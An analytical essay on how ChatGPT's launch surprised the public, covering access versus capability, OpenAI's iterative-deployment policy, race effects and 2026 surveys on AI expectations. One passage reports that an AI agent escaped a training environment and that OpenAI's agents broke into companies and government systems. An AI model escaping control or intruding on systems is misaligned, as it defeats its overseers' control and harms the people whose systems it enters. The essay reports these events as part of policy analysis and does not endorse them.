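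Public access is therefore not necessary for an AI shock. A capability can alarm institutions if people they trust vouch for it and the consequences are serious enough. This doesn't show that ChatGPT would have caused a shock without free public access. In 2022 no agency was warning the public about chatbots, and people might not have believed a warning about what an unreleased language model could do. By 2026 they had used AI for four years and had seen it solve famous mathematical problems, so they were much more willing to believe such a warning.

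### Why the answer depends on the comparison

People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether ChatGPT's success was "mainly" due to access. An example with invented attention scores shows how.

| | API only | Free chat page |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 10 |
| New model | 3 | 100 |

Moving from the old model on an API to the new model on a free page raises attention from 1 to 100, a gain of 99 points. If we add the free page first, attention goes from 1 to 10, so access gets credit for 9 points and capability for the other 90. If we add the new model first, attention goes from 1 to 3, so capability gets credit for 2 points and access for the other 97.

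| Order | Credit to access | Credit to capability |
|---|---|---|
| Access first | 9 | 90 |
| Capability first | 97 | 2 |
| Average of the two | 53 | 46 |

Both orders are arithmetically correct, but they give different results because most of the gain requires both changes. Alone, the free page would add 9 points and the new model would add 2. The other 88 points appear only when both changes are made, so whichever change comes last is credited with all 88. Averaging the two orders, which economists call the Shapley value, splits those points equally. The equal split is a fair convention, but it doesn't reveal a true share for each change.

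Even the average depends on whether we measure attention in multiples or points. The free page multiplies attention by 10 when it comes first and by about 33 when it comes last, while the new model multiplies it by 3 when it comes first and by 10 when it comes last. Averaging these multiples on a logarithmic scale gives access about 63% of the credit, compared with 54% when we count points.

Much of the real dispute follows this pattern. Schulman and Leike compared ChatGPT with similar models that developers already had, and concluded that access made the difference. Their comparison matches the bottom row of the scores, where the model stays the same and attention rises from 3 to 100. Someone who asks why ChatGPT succeeded where BlenderBot 3 had failed is comparing two free chat pages, as in the right-hand column, and will naturally credit the model. Neither is mistaken, because they are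 answering different questions.

The most important number is the 10 for the old model on a free page, because nobody has observed it. If the true figure were 60, the average would attribute 78 points to access and 21 to capability. BlenderBot 3 is the closest real example, but it was probably weaker than text-davinci-002, so it may suggest too low a figure. GPT-4 may suggest too high a figure for the new model on an API, which we put at 3, because ChatGPT had already given GPT-4 an audience that a new model on an API would not have had in 2022.

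### Few cases, many differences

Seven cases are too few to separate this many causes. Besides access, capability and framing, they differ in medium, country, cost and what the audience had already seen. ChatGPT also changed how people received everything that followed, so the later cases aren't independent of it. And all seven are cases that people remember. Many companies must have put mediocre chatbots on free pages to no effect, and including them would probably make the effect of access look smaller.

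In each of the cases with the largest responses, a wide audience got evidence that it found convincing and relevant to its interests. ChatGPT's users got it by trying the chatbot on their own work, and bitcoin's owners got it from a government warning. People could also try BlenderBot 3 themselves, but they found that it wasn't very good. Lemoine made a dramatic claim about LaMDA, but nobody could check it and his employer denied it.

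A free web page is a very effective way to show what a model can do, because it persuades people who have no reason to trust an AI company. It works only if the model does well when they try it. A company could test the effect of access more cleanly by offering the same model on a free page in some countries and only through an API in others, then comparing the attention it gets in each.

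## Does ChatGPT refute the case for releasing AI in small steps?

If most people notice a model only once they can easily try it, a company can release a long series of slightly better models and still surprise the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT under its policy of iterative deployment, which is meant to prevent such surprises by letting society adjust in many small steps instead of all at once.

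### OpenAI's case, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's launch. The company uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so planning for AGI would be very difficult without experience of weaker systems. Deploying weaker systems would provide that experience and give people and policymakers time to understand AI, adapt the economy and put regulation in place "while the stakes are relatively low".

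The policy is therefore meant both to teach the developer and to prepare society. Developers learn from release because users find faults that testers miss or underrate. ChatGPT served this purpose well, since its popularity forced OpenAI to deal with problems it had known about but not treated as urgent. The launch is harder to reconcile with the aim of preparing society.

Preparing society in small steps depends on two premises, which OpenAI doesn't spell out:

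1. Small steps in released capability produce small steps in what people believe AI can do.
2. Those small changes in belief lead people and institutions to adapt in time.

If beliefs stay the same through five releases and jump at the sixth, the first five have given nobody any time to adapt.

OpenAI restated the case in 2025 in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company said it had once expected AGI to arrive suddenly, but now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If AGI arrives suddenly, a developer can only practise for it by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI said it had done this in 2019, when it at first withheld its GPT-2 model. If progress is continuous, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

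Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, smallest version first, which looks more like an early case of iterative deployment than its opposite. In *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that it was unclear what OpenAI meant by "continuous".

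That ambiguity matters because a model can improve steadily without the public seeing steady improvement. OpenAI wrote that steady progress made it "possible for the world to experience incrementally better capabilities". In mid-2022, anyone who found OpenAI's Playground and knew what to type could experience those improvements, but very few people did.

By 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on time and ease of use. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, wrote that society "needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability", and that society and technology evolve together, which takes time. He added that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, described turning capability into tools people can actually use as a bigger task than capability itself. They also wanted an international organisation that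 could help slow the most advanced work when society's defences needed to catch up. (Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.)

Altman still defended the policy in November 2026. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, he told the DealBook summit that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. Twelve days later, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's launch, he and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

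Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under that proposal, a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and setting the first threshold according to whether people can still monitor what models do. This is stricter than the 2023 policy because the next step would have to wait for evidence. But that evidence concerns the models and their safeguards, and Constantin mentions no test of whether the public or its institutions have adapted to the last model.

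### Altman's second thoughts

In the January 2023 interview, Altman called gradual release the most responsible approach and counted GPT-3 and its API among the steps OpenAI had already taken. He said the step to ChatGPT "should have been predictable" (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). He was judging the step by how much the model had changed, but it was much larger for most of the public, who had missed the earlier ones.

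Altman went further in March 2024, when Lex Fridman asked him on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Sam Altman*) whether there would be more leaps like ChatGPT. Altman answered that progress felt "pretty continuous" to him. Fridman said that it looked like a series of leaps from outside, and Altman took this as a sign that the policy was failing. He said OpenAI's goal was "not to have shock updates to the world", and added, "I think we're somehow missing the mark". He wondered whether OpenAI should release its models "even more iteratively", perhaps starting with GPT-5, but said he didn't know what that would mean in practice.

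That spring he told an audience at Stanford that "AI and surprise don't go well together", according to Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024). He still thought iterative deployment was the best available approach, but he could imagine developments that would change his mind.

Altman, the best-known advocate of releasing AI in small steps, said the policy wasn't working as intended, which is some evidence against it. But his proposed remedy was to release models more iteratively, which most naturally means in smaller steps. Smaller steps would do little to help if people were surprised because they had not seen the earlier models.

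### Ten steps, with invented numbers

To see why, suppose a company improves its AI in ten steps, each raising capability by 1, and releases every version. The shock at each step is the average change in how capable people believe AI is. If everyone tries every version and updates their beliefs correctly, each shock is 1.

Now suppose that only 1% of people try every version, and the other 99% first try one at step ten. Each of the first nine shocks is 0.01. At step ten, the 1% update by 1 and everybody else updates by 10, so the shock is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 9.91. The ten shocks add up to 10 in both cases, and access changes only their timing.

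The same arithmetic can be used to compare possible remedies.

| What the company does | Largest shock |
|---|---|
| Everyone tries all ten versions | 1 |
| 1% try every version, the rest only the tenth | 9.91 |
| The same, but with twenty steps of 0.5 | 9.905 |
| 1% try every version, the rest every second one | 1.99 |
| 1% try the first four versions, everyone tries all the later ones | 4.96 |
| 1% try every version, the rest wait until a twelfth | 11.89 |

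Halving the size of each step barely changes the largest shock, because most people still encounter all the progress at once. Giving everyone access at every second step reduces that shock by about 80%. So if OpenAI wanted to spare the public a shock, it would have done better to open a chat page for an earlier model than to release more versions through the API.

The model leaves out a good deal. People also learn from newspapers and friends, so the 99% would have updated their beliefs at least a little. But some developers who used the older models for months still underrated them, so even the 1% would not have kept up perfectly. Beliefs can also overshoot. When they do, the shock is larger than the gap it closes, and the total no longer stays at 10. In January 2023, for example, Altman complained that people expected GPT-4 to be an actual AGI and were "begging to be disappointed".

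It also matters who is in the 1%. They were mostly developers, who had little reason to warn schools about the effect on homework. If they had been education ministers and newspaper editors, institutions might have started to prepare long before the public noticed.

These complications change the size of the shocks but not the basic problem. As long as most people first encounter the technology late, the first premise is false, no matter how small the steps between models are.

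### Had OpenAI really tried the policy?

Defenders of iterative deployment can answer that the API never exposed society to the technology, so ChatGPT's launch was the first real test of the policy and not evidence that it failed. OpenAI's rules support this defence, since they for a long time kept developers from offering open-ended chatbots to a wide audience.

This defends the idea well, but it doesn't work for OpenAI, which counted the API as deployment at the time. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists putting models in OpenAI's API as one way to promote their use, and Altman has repeatedly included GPT-3 among the steps that were supposed to prepare the world. If supporters of gradual release decide only after each surprise that the earlier releases didn't count, no surprise could be evidence against the policy. They would need to say in advance what counts as exposure, for example that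 a third of adults have used a model, or that most teachers can say roughly what it does.

OpenAI also had a sensible reason to start with the API. A small group of approved developers can do less harm than the whole public, and the company can watch them more closely. But a release small enough to control easily is too small for society to learn much from it, so the policy's two purposes, limiting harm and helping society adapt, conflict.

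By 2026 OpenAI had largely settled this conflict in favour of releasing models to many users. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026) summarises an interview from that August in which Altman described giving each generation of models to more than a hundred million people as soon as possible and watching for failures. Most improvements now reach a huge audience through a chat page soon after they are made, which is much closer to the policy OpenAI had described.

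Even free public access doesn't guarantee that people's beliefs about AI will change in small steps. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published three years after ChatGPT's launch, called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". Some of those people may have known about the newer abilities and had no need for them. But the remark suggests that free access solves only part of the problem.

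### How much time does a step need?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a different argument against the policy in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He argued that a company that really wanted a gradual transition would release a model, wait until society had adapted to it, and only then release the next. Instead, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4 all reached the public within three and a half months.

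One of his readers replied that society hasn't fully adapted to cars, processed food or social media either, so developers who had to wait for full adaptation might wait forever. That is a fair objection to a literal demand for full adaptation, but it doesn't justify the pace of early 2023. A school that learned about ChatGPT in December had barely begun to rewrite its homework rules when a much stronger model arrived in March.

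This objection concerns the second premise. Even if everyone noticed every step, they would need time to respond, and how much time depends on the institution. A teacher can change an assignment in a week, but a legislature may need years to pass a law. Small steps that teachers can keep up with can therefore still come much too fast for legislatures.

Altman has his own evidence that people adapt slowly. In the August 2026 interview, he recalled expecting GPT-4 to transform the software business immediately. It didn't, because people kept buying from the same companies and using the same tools. Even he still copied and pasted text and handled email the old way, though he had an AI agent that could have done much of it. He called this inertia good because it makes the transition smoother, according to 虎嗅网.

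That is true of the economy, where slow adoption gives workers and firms more time. It is less reassuring for safety, because a company that doesn't use a new AI system avoids the disruption but can still be attacked by someone who does. Slow adoption delays a new model's benefits and some of its harms, but it may not delay the harms that come from other people's use of the model.

Some developers have since begun to leave more time between steps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November 2026 that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones (Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). The six-week delay is mainly for improving the model's security and its alignment (how well its behaviour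 matches what people intend). This may make the model safer, but six weeks is far too little time for a parliament to adapt to the previous model.

Capabilities can also reach the outside world without being released. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training environment. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI's agents had broken into several companies and into government systems. Altman called these incidents learning experiences, and perhaps they were, but outsiders had to deal with the agents without a chance to get used to them first, which gradual release is supposed to prevent.

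### An early shock at low stakes

A bolder defence holds that the ChatGPT shock was an example of the policy working as intended. Language models were bound to shock society at some point, it argues, and a chatbot that invented references was a safer way for that to happen than a system that could do serious damage. Altman made much the same argument in January 2023. He said the debate about ChatGPT and education had begun while the stakes were still low, which was better than releasing "what the whole industry will have in a few years" with no time to adjust.

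In the step model, waiting longer would have made the shock larger. If the public had first tried the technology at step twelve, the shock would have been 11.89 instead of 9.91, and a more powerful system would have caused it. The response to GPT-4 is also consistent with this view. GPT-4 drew less attention than ChatGPT despite being a bigger improvement, perhaps partly because most of the surprise had already come with ChatGPT.

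OpenAI's failure to predict the reaction matters little to this defence. If a company releases weak systems early, nobody needs to foresee which one will cause an uproar, because whichever one does will still be weak. A company that waited until it could predict the public's response might wait until the system was dangerous.

But this defence changes the policy's aim from avoiding shocks to having them early. The two aims can conflict, as they did in November 2022, and in 2024 Altman was still describing the aim as no shocks at all. The defence also depends on the stakes having been as low as they looked. A chatbot that writes bad essays does limited damage by itself, but if its success leads companies to build more dangerous systems sooner, the stakes of releasing it were higher than its abilities suggest.

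### Would GPT-4 have done the same?

Paul Christiano argued in early 2023 that OpenAI deserved less blame for this than its critics thought. In his view, ChatGPT had such an impact because there was a gap between what released AI could do and what people believed it could do. That gap was going to close sooner or later, and GPT-4 probably would have closed it if ChatGPT hadn't.

The dates make this plausible. GPT-4 was already trained when ChatGPT came out, and OpenAI released it 104 days later. If OpenAI would have released GPT-4 on that date even without ChatGPT, then ChatGPT brought the shock forward by about 15 weeks.

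But GPT-4 could have closed the gap only if ordinary people could try it. In March 2023 subscribers used it through ChatGPT, which already had a vast audience. Without ChatGPT, OpenAI might have released GPT-4 to developers first, as it had done with GPT-3, and the public might not have heard of it for months. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, would probably have closed the gap eventually, but nobody knows whether Microsoft would have launched it as early without ChatGPT's example. So 15 weeks is better understood as a low estimate of how much sooner the shock came because of ChatGPT.

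Christiano's argument also weakens the defence that ChatGPT was a useful early warning. If the public was going to find out by March anyway, the launch gave governments and schools only a few extra months of notice.

Christiano thought it reasonable to believe that releasing ChatGPT had been a really destructive decision. But he disputed the size of the effect that Oliver Habryka, his opponent in the debate about RLHF, attributed to the release.

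### Did the launch start a race?

OpenAI warned in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that deployment might at some point do more harm than good, for instance by "accelerating an unsafe race", and said it would then significantly change its plans. Habryka thought deployment was already accelerating such a race. He guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, by alarming Google and raising OpenAI's value.

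Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. Habryka then explained that his estimate of total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, including internal spending by firms such as Google and Microsoft. On those totals, $10 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and estimated that such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

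Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected the money that ChatGPT attracted to go more directly into building AGI than most AI investment does, so he thought each dollar would have perhaps three to five times the effect. Multiplying Christiano's one or two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks. Habryka went higher because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made an enormous difference to the race.

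All of these numbers are guesses, and some of the inputs are very uncertain. Another participant thought the investment totals were too high and suggested about $50 billion for the major companies in 2023. An extra $10 billion would then be a fifth of the total, but the smaller total also makes it harder to believe that ChatGPT added that much. The estimates reflect a more general disagreement, in which Christiano tends to think that technology follows from fundamentals such as better hardware and algorithms, while Habryka gives more weight to single events.

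Alexander described a much larger change, though he was writing about OpenAI's work as a whole. He noted that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had moved their expected date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, which left safety researchers eight years instead of twenty. He suspected that the forecasters had overreacted, and one of his readers doubted that OpenAI had sped anything up by more than a year. A change in forecasts is also weak evidence that progress has sped up, because forecasters may instead have discovered how advanced AI already was. Many people learned this from ChatGPT.

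#### Weeks gained and weeks lost

Society needs time between noticing the technology and having to live with AGI. If ChatGPT made people notice 15 weeks earlier and, as Christiano guessed, brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, society gained 11 to 14 weeks of that time. If it brought AGI forward by 8 to 16 weeks, as Habryka estimated, the result ranges from a gain of seven weeks to a loss of one.

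This is a crude calculation. If the public would otherwise have stayed unaware for a year, the launch gave far more than 15 weeks of warning. But investors and rival companies would then have stayed unaware for longer too, so ChatGPT would also be responsible for more of the race. The attention that alerted governments also alerted Google's managers, and it is hard to see how a launch could have greatly affected one group but hardly affected the other.

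Counting weeks also leaves out Habryka's main worry, that more companies would join the race and that giants like Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the existing AI laboratories and make regulation harder. One participant in the discussion replied that very large companies often welcome regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller competitors can't. The participant also thought a wave of disruptive AI products might make the public more willing to regulate AI. Support for regulation did rise among American local officials over the following months, but the race also continued.

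OpenAI described the split over the launch as a "Rorschach test". It wrote that people who expected AI to progress continuously saw ChatGPT as a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden break saw it as harmful. This explains some of the disagreement, but the race objection applies even if progress is continuous. Faster progress still leaves less time between steps, and releasing AI in small steps depends most on that time.

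Altman has said that the safest course is for AGI to begin soon and then develop slowly. On that view, starting a few weeks earlier does no harm if the later stages stay slow. Competition puts that slow pace at risk, as he has partly acknowledged. He told Fridman in 2024 that he was nervous about an arms race and in some ways felt its pressure (Lex Fridman Podcast). In 2026 OpenAI said that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and argued for shared rules so that cautious laboratories do not fall behind.

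Those remarks show that competition had made it harder to slow down, but not how much of the competition came from ChatGPT, since the money and computing power behind that competition grew for many reasons over four years. Still, a company that depends on leaving time between steps has a strong reason not to make its rivals hurry, and OpenAI's early accounts of the policy discussed this much less than the benefits of release.

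### Is a world without shocks what we want?

The case for small steps assumes that shocks are bad for decision-making. Altman told Fridman that he wanted the world to think about how to govern AI before it was "under the gun" and had to rush. In the same answer he said that iterative deployment gets the world to pay attention and take AGI seriously. It may be difficult to have both the time to think and the attention. Parliaments had more than two years of GPT-3 to think calmly about language models, but they talked about AI much more after ChatGPT startled people.

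If each step in AI progress is small enough to ignore, people may ignore all of them. OpenAI has noticed that people can take gradual progress for granted. In 2025 it remarked that AI had passed the popular version of the Turing test, a milestone people had discussed for decades, and that daily life carried on (OpenAI).

Whether this is a serious problem depends on what makes institutions act. Suppose, in the step model, that a government acts only when a single shock is larger than 3. If everyone updates by 1 at each step, it never acts. If the public first tries the technology at step ten, the government acts, but late. Suppose instead that it acts when people's average belief about AI's capability reaches 5. If everyone updates at every step, it acts at step five. If most people don't update until step ten, it acts at step ten.

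Opening the technology to everyone at step five works under both rules, because it produces a shock of 4.96 and brings the average belief to 5. The numbers are invented, but the reason it works doesn't depend on them. An early and fairly large surprise attracts attention without using up most of the available time. ChatGPT may have been roughly this sort of surprise, but how closely it fits depends on how much further AI had to go, which nobody knew in 2022.

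Parliaments give some support to both rules, because their discussion of AI surged after the launch and had grown further by early 2026.

In January 2023, Altman said Covid had shown him that society can adjust to massive changes faster than he would have thought. This somewhat undermines his own case for gradual release, since the pandemic was so abrupt. But Covid also showed the drawbacks of sudden change. Governments acted quickly in 2020, but many of their decisions were costly and some were poor, and most people would have preferred a few more months' notice.

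Institutions also react to a shock at different speeds. Google reacted to ChatGPT within weeks, whereas few of the AI bills American state legislators introduced in 2023 became law that year. A sudden public launch gives companies a reason to speed up long before governments can write rules for them. Regulators and schools would have a better chance of keeping up if they had access to a model for some months before its public launch and used it.

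## Do people notice new capabilities they have not tried?

By December 2023, subscribers had been able to use GPT-4 for nine months. When Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who often speaks about AI, asked his audiences who had used the free version of ChatGPT, almost everyone raised their hands. When he asked about GPT-4, almost no one did. Mollick argued that by making the "bad" AI the free one, OpenAI was keeping most people from seeing why the few who used advanced systems were so impressed (quoted in Willison, 2023). If he was right, the free version, which had introduced the public to language models, was by then giving people an outdated idea of them.

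A show of hands is rough evidence, and it measures only what people had used. Someone who had read about GPT-4's bar exam score could know that it was much better than the free model without paying $20 a month for it. Mollick inferred a perception gap, the difference between what released AI can do and what people believe it can do, from a gap in use. Later evidence suggests that the two gaps have differed in practice.

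### Reasoning models before and after GPT-5

The lag that Mollick noticed ended in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, when OpenAI gave free users GPT-4o, a model at least as good as the original GPT-4. A new lag began in September 2024, when subscribers got reasoning models. Free users could try a small one from January 2025, but only if they pressed a button. Subscribers had to pick theirs from a menu of confusingly named models.

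Few ChatGPT users used reasoning models when they had to select them from a menu. GPT-5, released in August 2025, switched to reasoning automatically. A few days after the launch, Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Willison (2025) took the figures as a sign of how few people had ever used the old menu to move up from GPT-4o. Before GPT-5, 93% of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a typical day even though they were already paying for access, so price can't have been the only obstacle.

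Because these are daily figures, they can understate how many people had ever tried a reasoning model. The share of subscribers who used one in a week could be anywhere from 7%, if the same people used one every day, to 49%, if different people did each day (7 × 7%). For free users, the upper end of that range is less than 7%.

After GPT-5 launched, at least seven times as many free users were using a reasoning model each day. But the reaction on social media was muted, according to Fast Company (2025), and many people were confused or angry that OpenAI had removed older models they liked. This suggests that trying a new capability is not enough to produce a shock. Fast Company thought OpenAI had misjudged its audience because so few people had been using reasoning models. That may be right, but it makes the muted reaction more puzzling, because people who had never used a reasoning model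 had the most to be surprised by.

Part of the explanation is that 93% of free users still didn't use a reasoning model on a given day. The automatic switch between models also broke for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", as Altman wrote in a post that Willison (2025) reproduces. And DeepSeek's free app had already shown many people what a reasoning model could do. Someone who asks for a recipe or a birthday message may also get much the same answer from either kind of model. Automatic switching makes a new capability easier to use but also easier to miss, because people may not know which model answered. OpenAI promised to make that clearer.

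### Who used the strongest tools in 2026

By 2026 the free and paid products differed in kind as well as quality. Willison (2026) pointed out in April that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model with a self-reported knowledge cutoff of April 2024. The model was about two years behind, though he thought many people would assume that the AI they can talk to is the smartest one. He quoted Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, who observed that the free voice mode was failing simple questions in popular videos while OpenAI's most expensive coding agent could work on a program for an hour.

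Karpathy also thought that people's opinions depended on what they used AI for. According to The Decoder, developers can train a model most efficiently on tasks where a computer can check the result, so progress has been fastest in areas such as programming and mathematics. A person who buys the best subscription and uses it to plan holidays might reasonably conclude that little has changed.

OpenAI calls the difference between what its models can do and what people do with them a "capability overhang". In January 2026 it reported that its typical power user used seven times as much of the models' "thinking capabilities" as its typical user. It measured this by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while working out an answer. The chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, described the difference as seven times the "intelligence" (Fortune (2026)), which overstates what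 a token count measures. Some difference is also expected because power users are chosen for their heavy use. heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* adds that OpenAI would profit from the extra use it recommends, and that it equates more reasoning with more productivity.

OpenAI reports that among more than 70 countries with the highest ChatGPT use, some used three times as much reasoning per person as others, and income alone didn't explain the difference. Companies differ even more. According to OpenAI, the 10% of its business customers that used AI most produced 2.6 times as much output per active user as typical firms in January, and 8.3 times as much by the summer. Some of that growth probably reflects how much text coding agents produce, since they accounted for 64% of the output by June. But all these firms were OpenAI customers, which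 suggests that habits and skill now separate users at least as much as access to a model does.

Even people with access to ChatGPT take time to learn what it can do. After six months, individuals send 50% more messages a day and use it for twice as many kinds of work, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. That comparison may leave out people who gave up before then, so it probably overstates how much a typical newcomer learns.

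### What Americans and Anthropic's staff believe

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) wrote in September that most people find AI only modestly useful, while many who build it or use it constantly fear that it could destroy humanity. Two surveys from August suggest that the first group does know what AI can already do.

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked American adults and staff at Anthropic, where the research was done, mostly the same questions. For eight tasks, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, respondents estimated when AI would be technically able to match a skilled professional, whether or not companies would use it. The two groups gave similar answers about the present but very different ones about 2030.

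| | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of own working time that AI could cover by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of own current work by 2030 | 5% | over half |
| A task now takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |

Only Americans with jobs were asked the two questions about their own work, and the American figure in the last row covers only those who use AI at work.

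The two samples were large but different. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the full report, lists 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees. The polling company Morning Consult drew the adults from an online panel that people choose to join, and weighted their answers to match the population. The panel leaves out people who don't use the internet, who probably know less about AI than most. Half of the adults answered about 2027 and half about 2030, while all the employees answered about 2030.

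Between 12% and 21% of the adults answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the researchers left those answers out of the percentages. The 39% who expected a Nobel-level discovery are therefore only about 31% to 34% of everyone asked. The staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option.

The groups' agreement about the present is evidence against a large perception gap, at least for tasks this broad, but it doesn't show that either group was right. A person can agree that AI writes code as well as a professional without knowing what an agent can do in an afternoon. The groups differed widely on the last row of the table, which concerns present experience. Anthropic's staff may have better tools, more practice, or more of the kind of work that AI does well.

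*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents there were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even staff in non-technical jobs would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Employees who have watched this unusual change happen within a year or two have good reason to expect more.

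Sacher and colleagues also found that people in both groups who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and that the link was about equally strong in each group. The groups seem to reason about jobs in much the same way but start from different expectations of AI. Experience may explain those expectations, but there are other possible reasons. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to apply for a job at Anthropic, and once there they have a financial interest in its success. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these causes.

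### How good were the forecasts?

Eighteen months of forecasts suggest that the staff's higher expectations were not simply hype. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

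| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic together earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers: an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem solved around 2054 | September 2026 |

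The last forecast is the median from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and could try almost any model on the market. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Unfamiliarity with current models can't explain errors like these. Todd's explanation is that progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last. Many of Todd's forecasts fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

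Forecasters did better in other scorings. Epoch AI, a research group, found that most median forecasts for the end of 2025 were fairly close. The forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where models did 20 points better than expected. But Todd's scoring suggests that most of the forecasters who were accurate about 2025 were badly wrong about FrontierMath in 2026.

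People who expected extremely fast progress also overestimated its speed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored their own scenario of a rapid rise to superintelligence and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. At 75%, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 months.

In Todd's account, forecasts become more accurate from the public to experts to company leaders. Access to new models increases in roughly the same order, but so does enthusiasm about AI. Optimists would have forecast well in a period of fast AI progress whatever their reasons, so the ranking doesn't establish that seeing more models produces better forecasts.

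Most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on national output or employment by now. The record therefore supports the Anthropic staff's expectations about capability more than the economic growth those expectations imply. When Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median employee's answers implied 17.1% growth in the US economy in 2030, compared with 5.4% for the median adult.

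### Present ability, future ability and unreleased models

A company that wants the public to be less surprised needs to know what the public is wrong about. In 2022 most people had no idea what released models could do. By 2026 their ignorance was limited to particular tools and tasks, such as agents that work unsupervised for hours. Expectations about the future now differ much more, and letting people try a model helps less with those. People can see how good a chatbot is in one evening, but to see how fast it is improving they need to try it again some months later, and someone who uses the same voice mode for two years will see no improvement.

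The effect of unreleased models is harder to account for. Anthropic's employees may have worked with models that nobody outside the company had seen, which could have raised their expectations for 2030. But we would then expect them to rate today's AI more highly than the public did, unless they thought the question was about released models.

Some evidence suggests that the public notices capabilities it can't try. Morning Consult repeated its survey with 7,613 adults between 17 and 24 September 2026. The share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%, the largest change on any question and more than one would expect from chance. Earlier that month, OpenAI had published a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. Hardly anyone could have repeated that work at home or judged the proof. Morning Consult didn't ask why people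 had changed their minds, but news of the solution is a plausible reason.

Five points is a small response to one of the most famous results in mathematics, and the economic growth implied by the median answer rose only from 5.4% to 5.6%. People may have accepted that AI could make great discoveries without expecting their own lives to change much. News of a result seems able to change what people believe about a particular ability, but using a tool at work probably does more to change what they expect for themselves.

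### Giving free users better models sooner

The most direct way to address Mollick's complaint is to shorten the lag between free and paid models. The same lag also leaves free users further behind when progress speeds up. If capability rises by one point a month, a free model that is six months old is six points behind the best model, but at two points a month it is 12 points behind.

OpenAI has given free users a more capable model at least twice, with GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5 in 2025. The GPT-5 release greatly increased daily use of reasoning models but didn't produce anything like the reaction to ChatGPT. A company that wants society to adapt without shocks might still be pleased with that result, provided that people also learned something. Altman's figures show that people used the models more, but not whether they learned anything.

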